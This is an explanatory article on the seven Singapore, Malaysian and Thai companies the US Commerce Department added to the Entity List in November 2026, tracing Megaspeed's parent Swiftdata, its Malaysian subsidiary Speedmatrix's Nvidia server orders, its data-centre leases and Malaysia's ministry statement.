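# The six companies added to the US Entity List with Megaspeed in November 2026

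## The November 2026 listing and the companies it named

Under US export rules, exporters need a licence to send goods or technology to the foreign companies and people on the US government's Entity List. On 23 November 2026, during a leadership crisis at the chip designer Nvidia, the US Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list. The best known is Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. (Megaspeed), a Singapore cloud company that was once a large Nvidia customer. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which means sending controlled goods to an unauthorised user or place, or for an unauthorised purpose.

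The other six firms had drawn far less notice than Megaspeed. Their names and countries in the table below come from the rule that added them. Most of the roles in the last column come from internal Megaspeed documents (110 entries from 2024 and 2025), which Reuters described on 1 December in *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026).

| Firm | Country in the rule | Owner or tie to Megaspeed | Reported role |
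|---|---|---|---|
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Parent company of Megaspeed | Owns Megaspeed; absent from the large deals Reuters described |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group | Rents computing power from Megaspeed and pays deposits for it |
| Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary of Megaspeed | Buys Nvidia servers |
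| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | An affiliate, according to press reports; has a unit next door to Speedmatrix | Absent from the large deals Reuters described |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Presumably the "Indonesian subsidiary" in the documents | Loans |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Megaspeed's Thai unit | Agreed to buy server parts for a Bangkok data centre |

Reuters could not establish which of the recorded deals went ahead, so the last column describes only what the firms signed or planned. Liang (2026) identified Swiftdata as Megaspeed's parent in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) identified Apex as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary and reported Alibaba's objection that the listing is "erroneous" because Apex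 has never diverted restricted chips.

### How a company gets onto the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations and users. Most of these rules depend on the product and the country it is going to, but the Entity List applies to named parties. Once BIS lists a company, sellers need licences to supply it with items that an unlisted company in the same country could buy without one. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from a third country and transfers within one country, so a reseller in Singapore needs a licence to supply a controlled server to a listed firm there.

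The legal test for a listing does not require proof. In the text of its October 2025 additions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A company can therefore be listed for what officials think it may do. US law also lets BIS add a company without giving notice or inviting comment beforehand.

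The End-User Review Committee decides on changes to the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote, but removing or changing an entry requires a unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). A single department can therefore block a removal that all the others support.

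The majority rule also means that the other departments can, in principle, outvote Commerce, which makes the delay before this listing a little odd. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who had pressed for the listing, named State, Treasury and War (the Defense Department's newer name) among its supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the delay by saying that "commerce has the pen", presumably meaning that BIS drafts and issues the rule, whatever the other members want.

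The wait was part of a wider lull in additions to the Entity List, which the seven companies ended after more than a year. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) described the absence of additions since October 2025 as a sharp break from earlier years. It warned that buyers who want to evade controls keep switching to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of them.

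### The text of the rule

The rule, titled "Additions to the Entity List", is document 2026-23999 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS filed it for public inspection at 4:15 p.m. Washington time on 23 November, and it took effect the same day. The Federal Register formally published it on 25 November. The fullest account of the rule's contents is 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

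All seven companies received the same terms. Suppliers need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary components, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it will refuse them unless there is a strong reason to grant them. These terms are much harsher than those of the rule BIS had brought into force four days earlier, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That rule requires licences only for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and it exempts US-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. Officials judge applications under it case by case. BIS also warned in the rule that it might add foreign parties involved in evasion to the Entity List.

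Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the single sentence in which BIS gave its ground for the November additions. BIS saw a "significant risk" that the seven companies were taking part, or would come to take part, in diverting high-end computing goods to unauthorised uses or users. This is the third of the three situations in the legal test. BIS did not state that any of the seven had diverted a chip. Neither China nor Nvidia appears in the sentence, although both dominate the news coverage.

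The rule also gives readers little from which to work out the reasoning. As 日本時事新聞 points out, BIS described no ownership ties among the seven, no transactions, no instance of diversion and no suspected recipient. Bot Mutiny adds that BIS did not name a parent company for Apex. The rule uses the same sentence to justify listing a parent company, a buyer of servers and a customer of the business, although their roles in any diversion would have to be quite different. The legal test requires specific facts, so BIS must believe that it has some for each firm, but it has not published them. They may come from the Commerce and Justice Departments' ongoing investigations into Megaspeed, which had produced no reported criminal charges when the rule came out.

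The rule's only clues to how the companies are connected are their addresses and aliases. BIS lists the same three Malaysian addresses for Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International: one in Johor Bahru, one in Klang, and unit B0342 of Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in the state of Johor. MSFusion has four addresses, including unit B0341 in the same block. A shared address is generally weak evidence of shared ownership, since a registration agent may use one office for many unrelated clients, but that explanation is less likely when all three addresses match.

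BIS lists the three Singapore companies on different streets, with Megaspeed on Beach Road and Collyer Quay, Swiftdata on Sin Ming Lane and Venture Drive, and Apex on Bras Basah Road. It places Megaspeed (Thailand) in the Pathum Wan district of Bangkok and gives it the same two aliases as Megaspeed, "7Road International" and "7Road International Pte. Ltd." Megaspeed used to trade as 7Road International. "Pte. Ltd." indicates a Singapore company, so officials may have copied the alias into the Thai company's entry by mistake, or they may regard the two firms as one business.

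BIS probably listed the subsidiaries one by one because its Affiliates Rule was suspended. That rule, issued in September 2025, automatically extends the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. Two weeks before the Megaspeed listing, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Ownership alone therefore carried no restriction on 23 November, and the Entity List would not have covered Speedmatrix if BIS had listed only Megaspeed. Any subsidiary that BIS did not name remains outside the list for now. Even if the Affiliates Rule had been in force, listing Megaspeed would not have covered Apex, because Apex belongs to Alibaba rather than Megaspeed.

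### Seven companies, and two different sixes

The listing named seven companies: Megaspeed, five firms that appear to belong to its group, and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary that deals with Megaspeed as a customer. The evidence for group membership is thinnest for MSFusion. Press reports have muddled the count. Stanciuc wrote that the filing caught Megaspeed and "six firms seen as Megaspeed affiliates", which gives the right total but misdescribes Apex. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported an Alibaba subsidiary plus six companies affiliated with Megaspeed. Those six include Megaspeed itself, so a reader who counts it separately gets eight companies. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* correctly reported seven companies, of which Apex is the Alibaba subsidiary.

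Mistakenly calling Apex an affiliate also makes a purchase between two separate businesses look like an internal transfer, and it hides that BIS listed a subsidiary of one of China's largest technology companies.

BIS listed three companies under Malaysia, but on 24 November the Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that only two Malaysian companies were on the list, in Utusan Malaysia's *Hanya 2 syarikat Malaysia disenarai AS* (2026). The company missing from that count is almost certainly PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" marks an Indonesian company, though BIS gives only Malaysian addresses for it.

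### What Megaspeed does

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The group buys servers built around Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres that it mostly rents from others, and charges customers to use the computing power over a network. Customers can therefore use the chips from another country without the chips being moved. The documents that Reuters reviewed include a May 2025 entry for a US$897 million agreement with the Malaysian operator YTL DC South, which covers 96 megawatts of capacity over seven years and requires a US$300 million bank guarantee. (Operators measure data centres by the electrical power they can supply, because power limits how many chips will run.) Smaller Malaysian leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science come to US$122 million, US$66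 million and US$53 million respectively. The group's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries also signed about US$300 million of cloud-services agreements with each other. That would fit an arrangement in which one company holds the servers and another deals with the customers, though Reuters did not say so.

Megaspeed's deals grew steeply within months. In late 2024 the entries involving Apex include monthly computing agreements of around US$14 million to US$16 million each. By March 2025 two amendments to a longer agreement with Apex called for refundable deposits of US$2.12 billion and US$1.52 billion. Comparing monthly payments with deposits on a contract running to 2028 exaggerates the growth of the business, but the jump shows how far Megaspeed's plans had expanded. The Straits Times notes that the headline total of US$13.3 billion includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions,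 so it is neither revenue nor a sum of completed sales. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, yet an entry from that August still outlines a proposed US$781 million deal with a firm called Computility Technology for another 100 megawatts, due in two phases during 2026. Megaspeed maintains that it takes export control law seriously and cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported eleven days before the listing that the company had hired an American law firm to count its Nvidia processors and check its compliance.

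## Swiftdata: the Singapore company that owns Megaspeed

Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. owns all 10 million of Megaspeed's shares, according to the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), Singapore's company registrar. Neither Liang nor Reuters could reach Swiftdata in November 2026, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from its filings.

### The register entries

Swiftdata dates from October 2023 and is eight years younger than Megaspeed, the company it owns. Its sole director is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean also known as James Tan, and its company secretary is Khloe Ng Wei Shi. A company secretary handles a firm's legal filings and is often an outside professional with many clients. Tan and Ng hold the same posts at Megaspeed, and neither company lists any other officer. Reuters spelled the director's name "Tan Yong Peng" but was clearly describing the same man. AsiaOne reported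 that he became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later.

Two officers are the fewest that Singapore law allows, because a sole director cannot also act as secretary. Many small family businesses have the same arrangement, but it is more surprising at the parent of a company that had almost US$3 billion in assets at the end of 2024. It also means that nobody on the parent's board is independent of Megaspeed's management. Tan signed a Megaspeed statement on 12 November as the company's chairman and chief executive (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*).

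Singapore also requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there. As the sole director, Tan has to meet this requirement. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office described him as a Singaporean living in Shanghai, but it was repeating an earlier report about Megaspeed and does not establish where he ordinarily lives.

### The address at Midview City

In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit in Midview City, a business complex in the Sin Ming area of Singapore. When Liang visited for The Straits Times on 11 November, nobody answered the bell. Other tenants said that an interior design firm used the unit. The firm's co-founder told the newspaper that he leased it directly from Midview City, had worked there for more than four years and was its "sole occupier". He did not know Swiftdata, Megaspeed or their affiliates, and supposed that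 somebody had used his address "as a virtual address without our knowledge". The complex's manager cited data protection rules and would not say whether Swiftdata was a tenant.

The only visible link between the two firms is Ng, who is also company secretary of the interior design firm and of a holding company registered at the same unit. The address therefore probably got into Swiftdata's filings through a shared service provider, though no report has established who supplied it or whether anyone at the design firm agreed to its use.

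Swiftdata's previous address was in an office building in Jurong East, in western Singapore. A professional services firm occupied the premises when The Straits Times visited in October 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed* (2026). That looks like an ordinary arrangement, since such firms often let clients use their address. The Midview City address is odder because the occupier says he knew nothing about the arrangement.

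A registered address is where courts, creditors and government agencies can send a company formal papers. Every Singapore company must have one, and it must be open to the public for part of each working day. The company does not have to do business there, and a holding company may have no staff to work there. The visit is good evidence that Swiftdata was not working from Midview City, and it raises doubts about whether papers sent there would reach anyone responsible. It is only weak evidence that Swiftdata is a sham, and it does not help establish where any chips went.

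BIS seems to have had no better information, or at least published none. The two addresses in its rule are on Sin Ming Lane and on Venture Drive, which is in Jurong East, so they are probably the current and former addresses from the register. Exporters often check a customer's address against the Entity List as well as its name, so the listing could cause problems for the interior designers.

Megaspeed has an office with its logo on display in the Ocean Financial Centre, in Singapore's business district. Reporters from the news agency AFP found the glass doors locked and saw no staff, and neighbours had seen nobody come or go for months, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

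### How Megaspeed came to belong to Swiftdata

Megaspeed has changed owners at least twice. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, and shared its name with 7Road, a Chinese developer of browser games. In March 2023 it was renamed Megaspeed International, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Alice Huang, a businesswoman whose Chinese name is Huang Le, owned that firm and became Megaspeed's managing director the same month.

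In the second transfer, in November 2023, Huang Le Limited transferred its 10 million shares to Swiftdata, which was then weeks old. Huang gave up her directorship that month, and Tan took up his. None of the reports on the transfer includes a price.

Megaspeed remained the same legal company throughout these changes. Bloomberg dates its founding to 2023, which is reasonable for the cloud business, but the company itself was founded eight years earlier.

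Almost all of Megaspeed's growth came after Swiftdata took over. Megaspeed had about US$33 million in assets at the end of 2023 and almost no revenue that year. By the end of 2024, it had nearly US$3 billion in assets and annual revenue of US$294 million. Most of the hardware must therefore have arrived after Huang's eight months as managing director ended.

According to a headline in The New Indian Express, Megaspeed has said that she left in 2025, more than a year after she stepped down as a director. If that is right, she presumably kept another role there while the company expanded under Swiftdata's ownership. The register would not show such a role because it lists directors and secretaries but not ordinary managers or advisers.

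Megaspeed may also have a connection to the Chinese state. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to link Megaspeed, through a network of companies, to "historical Chinese state investment". The word "historical" suggests a past stake, perhaps from the 7Road years, which would not show who controls Megaspeed now.

### Who owns Swiftdata

Who owns Swiftdata is unclear from the press coverage. Reuters traced Megaspeed's ownership to Swiftdata but did not name Swiftdata's owners.

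Swiftdata's shareholders may not be hard to identify, because ACRA sells company profiles to the public that normally list them. But a listed shareholder can be a nominee or another company. Singapore also requires most companies to keep a separate record, which only officials can see, of the people who ultimately control them. US and Singaporean investigators could therefore know who controls Swiftdata even if the public does not.

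Two press reports address the question, but neither answers it. In AsiaOne's *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal* (2026), Reuters called Alice Huang "a controlling shareholder" of Megaspeed. She cannot literally be a shareholder if Swiftdata holds every share. She could control Megaspeed indirectly if she owned Swiftdata, but Reuters gave no evidence that she does. It seems more likely that Reuters was referring loosely to her holding in 2023.

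The other report supports the opposite conclusion, but it comes from Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator and a weak source. It cites an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations are all outside China. The statement about shareholders matches Megaspeed's own share register, which lists only a Singapore company. But Nvidia would have to know who owns Swiftdata to say who ultimately owns Megaspeed, and the aggregator doesn't indicate how Nvidia would know.

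### The group below Swiftdata

Megaspeed's accounts for 2024 record seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. A full list of names has not surfaced in the press. Reuters separately found Megaspeed affiliates in the United States, Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which are very likely the same five markets. Putting the two reports together with the BIS rule gives most of the chart:

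- **Owner or owners of Swiftdata:** unclear
  - **Swiftdata Pte. Ltd.** (Singapore): on the Entity List
    - **Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd.** (Singapore): on the Entity List
      - **Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd.** (Malaysia): on the Entity List
      - **PT Megaspeed International** (listed under Malaysia, but presumably Indonesian): on the Entity List
      - **Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd.** (Thailand): on the Entity List
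      - **Megaspeed Australia** (Australia): not named in the rule
      - **A company registered in Delaware** (United States): not named in the rule
      - **Two more subsidiaries**, names unknown; MSFusion, which is on the Entity List, may be one of them

Apex is not in the chart because it belongs to Alibaba.

If the seven subsidiaries in the accounts include all five companies that have been named or located, two are left over, and at least one of the five countries must have more than one subsidiary. Malaysia is the most likely one, since Megaspeed does most of its business there. MSFusion could be one of the remaining two, but press reports call it only an affiliate, and an affiliate can have a different owner.

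At most four of the companies in the BIS rule can be Megaspeed subsidiaries: Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed (Thailand) and possibly MSFusion. At least three of the seven subsidiaries are therefore not on the Entity List, unless Megaspeed has closed or sold some since 2024. The Delaware company was unlikely to be listed because the list is for foreign parties.

The American and Australian companies both date from 2024, and the Australian company's filing names the Singapore company as its shareholder. Reuters did not report any Nvidia hardware at either. Megaspeed Australia's business address is a virtual office in Sydney. It resembles Swiftdata's address at Midview City, except that a concierge in Sydney confirmed that Megaspeed used the office there for administrative purposes.

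Both companies have the same sole officer, Kai Kang, who is also a director of the Malaysian, Indonesian and Thai units. The home address he gave is a newsagent's shop in Seymour, a town north of Melbourne. A woman there who said she was his mother told Reuters that he was based in Shanghai and had nothing to do with the company in Singapore. Her account is hard to reconcile with his company registrations in five countries, unless he did little more than lend his name. On paper, Tan runs the two Singapore companies at the top of the chart, and Kang is a director in every country below them.

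### Swiftdata's part in the chip business

Swiftdata's only known role is to own Megaspeed. No report so far describes Swiftdata itself buying, importing or moving a chip. Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed had imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and said the imports came through affiliates. In the internal documents Reuters reviewed, the affiliate that buys servers is Speedmatrix.

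Swiftdata is also missing from the published accounts of how the group raised money. Cheong and Liang reported that Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets directly to Apex in June 2024. They also described an allegation by Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, that Alibaba's money may have passed from Apex to Megaspeed and on to Megaspeed's overseas subsidiaries.

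Megaspeed's accounts suggest that its owners invested little. At the end of 2023 it had assets of US$32.9 million and liabilities of US$22.9 million, leaving US$10 million in equity. Financing had brought in US$10 million in cash that year, and the company has 10 million shares, so the shareholders probably paid about US$1 a share. It is unclear whether the money came from Huang Le Limited or Swiftdata. The amount was tiny compared with Megaspeed's liabilities a year later, which were almost US$3 billion. Those liabilities could include a loan from Swiftdata, but no report mentions one.

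The best evidence that Swiftdata was more than a holding company is its principal activity in the register, "hosting services by non-data centres". Megaspeed uses the same category for its cloud business, and a pure holding company would normally register as a holding company. But companies choose these descriptions themselves, and whoever filled in the form may have copied Megaspeed's entry, so this is weak evidence that Swiftdata ever ran a server.

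BIS had a practical reason to list Swiftdata, whether or not the company ever handled chips. Restrictions on a subsidiary do not apply to its parent, and even the suspended Affiliates Rule only extends restrictions from a parent to its subsidiaries. If BIS had listed Megaspeed but not Swiftdata, Tan could have placed the next order in Swiftdata's name, and the Entity List would not have required the supplier to get a licence.

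## Speedmatrix: the Malaysian subsidiary that bought and imported Nvidia servers

Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd. is the Megaspeed group company that bought Nvidia servers on a large scale. Internal documents reviewed by Reuters list about US$2.5 billion of its orders for servers and parts. The documents show only what Speedmatrix agreed to buy, but the Malaysian government has confirmed that the company imported servers and AI chips into Malaysia.

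### Premises, owner and directors

Speedmatrix has an office in Iskandar Puteri, a planned city in the state of Johor, across the water from Singapore. The Business Times ran a photograph of it with Tan's *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (2026). The photograph probably shows unit B0342 of Eko Galleria, the only Iskandar Puteri address among the three that BIS lists for both Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The other two are in Johor Bahru, Johor's capital, and Klang, a port district in the state of Selangor. BIS did not explain what Speedmatrix used them for.

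No report describes any of the three as a data centre. A supplier who checked only the delivery address against the Entity List could therefore miss a shipment for Speedmatrix, because the servers would go to somebody else's building.

Cheong and Liang saw corporate records that list Speedmatrix as Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) calls it an "affiliate", a broader term that can include subsidiaries. No report gives the size of Megaspeed's stake, so a minority partner may own part of Speedmatrix. Megaspeed's parent is Swiftdata, whose owners are unclear.

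Kai Kang, the sole officer of the group's American and Australian companies, is the only director the press has linked to the Malaysian business. Reuters called him a director of the "Malaysian unit", presumably Speedmatrix. Malaysian law requires a private company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives in the country. A woman who said she was Kang's mother told Reuters that he lives in Shanghai. If he does, Speedmatrix should have a second director, whom nobody has yet named.

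### A tenant with its own machines

Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and installs its own servers there, an arrangement known as colocation. The landlord supplies the building, electricity, cooling and usually the network connections, while the tenant decides who uses the servers. The landlord can see how much power a tenant draws, but generally cannot see which customers log in remotely or what work they do.

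Colocation also makes it fairly easy for a tenant to leave. Speedmatrix could move its servers to another building, or send them abroad if the law allowed it. An inspector who finds servers in a rack therefore learns only where they are that day, and needs a reliable record of what came in to tell whether anything has left.

### The orders

*Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 110 entries that Reuters reviewed as internal contract approvals. An approval is weaker evidence than an invoice or a shipping document because a company can approve a purchase and then cancel it. The Straits Times listed the largest entries. The unit prices in the table are the recorded price divided by the quantity. The last column estimates the number of GPUs, the processors that do the AI computing, assuming eight per server and 72 per GB300 module.

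| Order | Quantity | Recorded price | Price per unit | GPUs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 modules, July 2025 | 249 | US$804 million | US$3.23 million | 17,900 |
| Components for those modules | | US$136 million | US$0.55 million per module | |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | US$578 million | US$245,000 | 18,900 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | US$547 million | US$243,000 | 18,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | US$265 million | US$244,000 | 8,700 |
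| H200 servers | 818, originally 816 | About US$199 million | About US$243,000 | 6,500 |
| **Total** | | **About US$2.53 billion** | | **About 70,000** |

The assumption of eight GPUs per server is based on the price. A single H100 sold for very roughly US$30,000 in those years, and the standard server for training AI models combines eight of them with two ordinary processors, memory and fast network cards. A price of US$245,000 is about right for such a machine and far too high for a server with one or two GPUs.

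The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and normally costs more, so it is a little surprising that Speedmatrix agreed to pay the same for both. It may have ordered the H100 servers earlier, when they were scarcer, but this is a guess because Reuters gave a date only for the GB300 order.

The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. The name strictly refers to a board with one ordinary processor and two GPUs, which would cost far less than US$3.2 million. That price fits a whole rack, a cabinet about the height of a person in which 36 such boards and their 72 GPUs work as one large computer. Including the separate US$136 million for components would bring the price to about US$3.8 million per rack. Those components may have been cooling, power or networking equipment, but Reuters did not give details.

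Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, Thairath Online reported from customs data. If Speedmatrix received everything in the table, that would be about half of those chips. Reuters could not establish which deals the companies fulfilled. The H200 order grew from 816 servers to 818, which is a small sign that at least this order was live, because a buyer would be unlikely to add two servers to a purchase it had abandoned.

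Megaspeed bought servers as well as Speedmatrix. It signed a US$42 million supplement for 166 H800 units, which at about US$253,000 each were probably also eight-GPU servers. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers, and the US government barred its sale to China in October 2023. The group also bought networking equipment from two Chinese suppliers, Ruijie and Accelink. Reuters did not say which company placed those orders, and US export controls would not generally stop a Malaysian firm from buying Chinese equipment.

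### Aivres and its link to Inspur

Speedmatrix placed these orders with Aivres Systems, a server manufacturer in California. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology to help modernise China's military. Reuters did not report the size of the stake, and neither Aivres nor Inspur answered its questions.

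Buying from Aivres did not in itself breach the Entity List, because the list is for foreign parties and Aivres is American. When Nvidia or a distributor sells GPUs to a manufacturer in California, the sale is not an export because the GPUs stay in the country. The export happens when the manufacturer ships finished servers to Malaysia, and the manufacturer has to work out whether that shipment needs a licence. Inspur's listing would matter directly if Inspur itself took part in a sale, for instance as a buyer or middleman, but Reuters did not report that it had.

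It is harder to judge whether Aivres needed licences for Speedmatrix's orders. In 2024, the United States did not generally require licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS said in May 2025 that it planned extra requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, but the rule requiring licences for both countries seems to have come only on 19 November 2026. Since October 2023, however, US rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located.

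Swiftdata's ownership, which has not been established, therefore affects whether each order in the table needed a licence. If Swiftdata's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Aivres would have needed a licence to ship the servers to Johor. If not, the shipments could have been lawful without one, as long as Aivres had no reason to think the servers would go on to China or to some other prohibited user. Reuters could not establish whether anyone obtained the licences that the deals may have required.

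*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* reports that US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. In July, Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 racks, Nvidia's newest, from Aivres. The order is consistent with an attempt to get around Nvidia's refusal, but Speedmatrix may simply have been using its regular supplier. The list was internal to Nvidia, and it is not clear whether Nvidia also told server makers to refuse orders from Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

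Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to sell to Aivres and was finishing its checks on the company. That statement is about future sales and does not establish whether Nvidia supplied the chips for Speedmatrix's earlier orders, directly or through a distributor.

Megaspeed did not respond to Reuters about the documents. It has previously denied wrongdoing and says its operations comply with all applicable laws, including US export controls. News organisations have not reported any separate reply from Speedmatrix.

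### Orders that match Apex's contracts

Reuters did not report which customer each order was for, but some of the numbers match contracts with Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary to which Speedmatrix pledged equipment in 2024.

The closest match involves the GB300 racks. One of the Apex entries is a US$1.1 billion supplementary agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, with delivery due by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) Nvidia rates one GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training AI models, without counting the speedup from skipping zeros. Speedmatrix ordered 249 racks, which at that rating provide exactly 44,820 petaflops.

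The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It supports reading "module" as a full rack and suggests that Speedmatrix ordered the racks in July 2025 to supply Apex. The racks and their components cost US$940 million, so the agreement with Apex is worth roughly US$160 million more than the hardware. Rent, electricity and staff would have to come out of that difference, unless Apex was to pay for them separately.

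The second match is between a US$445 million Apex deal for 2,248 "computing modules" and Speedmatrix's order for exactly 2,248 H200 servers. Here "module" must mean a single server, since US$445 million would pay for only about 140 GB300 racks. The documents evidently use the word for whatever unit a contract covers, so other entries that mention modules also need to be checked against the price.

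Other Apex contracts have no obvious match among Speedmatrix's orders. In March 2025 Apex agreed to deposits for 615 modules and 440 Blackwell systems, 1,055 in all, at nearly US$3.5 million each. These too are probably racks, but Speedmatrix's largest orders include only 249. The group may have bought the rest in smaller lots or from other suppliers, or not at all.

Even when the numbers match, they show only which company rented the computing power. The documents Reuters reviewed do not name the end users or show whether anyone in China used the chips remotely, and they contain no evidence that hardware reached China.

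### The data-centre leases

The group's US$897 million agreement with YTL DC South, for 96 megawatts over seven years, is by far its largest lease in Malaysia. YTL DC South appears to belong to the Malaysian group YTL. YTL has a data-centre park at Kulai in Johor with a planned capacity of up to 1.2 gigawatts, according to w.media's *YTL Power and JLand to partner* (2026). If the 96 megawatts are at Kulai, the lease would take up about 8 percent of the park's planned capacity.

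The rent is about US$128 million a year. YTL DC South also wanted a US$300 million bank guarantee, a promise by a bank to pay if the tenant does not. That is more than two years' rent and slightly more than Megaspeed's 2024 revenue. A landlord might well ask for that much from a young company whose income depended heavily on one customer. Reuters did not report whether any bank issued the guarantee.

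The lease is about the right size for the servers in the table. An eight-GPU H100 or H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 6,516 that Speedmatrix ordered would need around 65 megawatts at full load. A GB300 rack draws about 135 kilowatts, so 249 of them would add about 34 megawatts. The total is close to 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The group was therefore planning for much more hardware than these orders covered. Besides YTL, it had the smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, worth a combined US$241 million. In August 2025 it was also considering another 100 megawatts from Computility Technology. The extra space would make sense if the group still expected to install the rest of the racks Apex had agreed to pay deposits on.

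Reuters did not say which Malaysian company signed any of these agreements. Speedmatrix is the most likely tenant, because MITI has described it as a tenant of data centres in Malaysia. But MITI did not name the landlords, so nobody has publicly matched Speedmatrix to a particular building. MSFusion could have signed some of the leases, and the landlord may have insisted that Megaspeed itself sign the largest one.

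### Deals within the group

Two sets of entries record business between Megaspeed companies. The larger set covers the cloud-services agreements, worth about US$300 million, between the Singapore and Malaysian companies. Reuters did not name the Malaysian company in this entry, but it was presumably Speedmatrix, which Reuters calls "Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary" elsewhere in the same account. Reuters also did not report which company was selling.

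Since Speedmatrix had the servers and Megaspeed already dealt with Apex, the most likely direction is from Malaysia to Singapore. That would mean the company whose contracts name the customer is different from the company that imported the chips.

The other entry is a US$44 million internal agreement for 200 H200 servers. Reuters named neither party. The price is US$220,000 per server, about a tenth less than Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres. It might be lower because the servers were used, or because the group chose a convenient price.

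Speedmatrix could sell 200 servers to Megaspeed without moving them from their racks in Johor. If the servers did cross a border, the transaction would be a re-export under US rules and, after July 2025, would also need a Malaysian permit. An entry in a list of contract approvals does not show whether the servers moved.

### MITI's statement of 13 November

Ten days before the US listing, MITI published a statement about Megaspeed and Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry was responding to allegations that Speedmatrix may have helped deliver restricted chips to China. The ministry said it had never cleared either company. As part of their regular monitoring of the industry, its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry said a visit "should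 not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared".

MITI called any other account "inaccurate" and warned companies against misrepresenting their dealings with government agencies. The ministry seems to have been replying to someone who had cited the visits as a sign of approval, though it did not say who. Megaspeed had said the day before that it cooperated with US inspections, which is a different claim.

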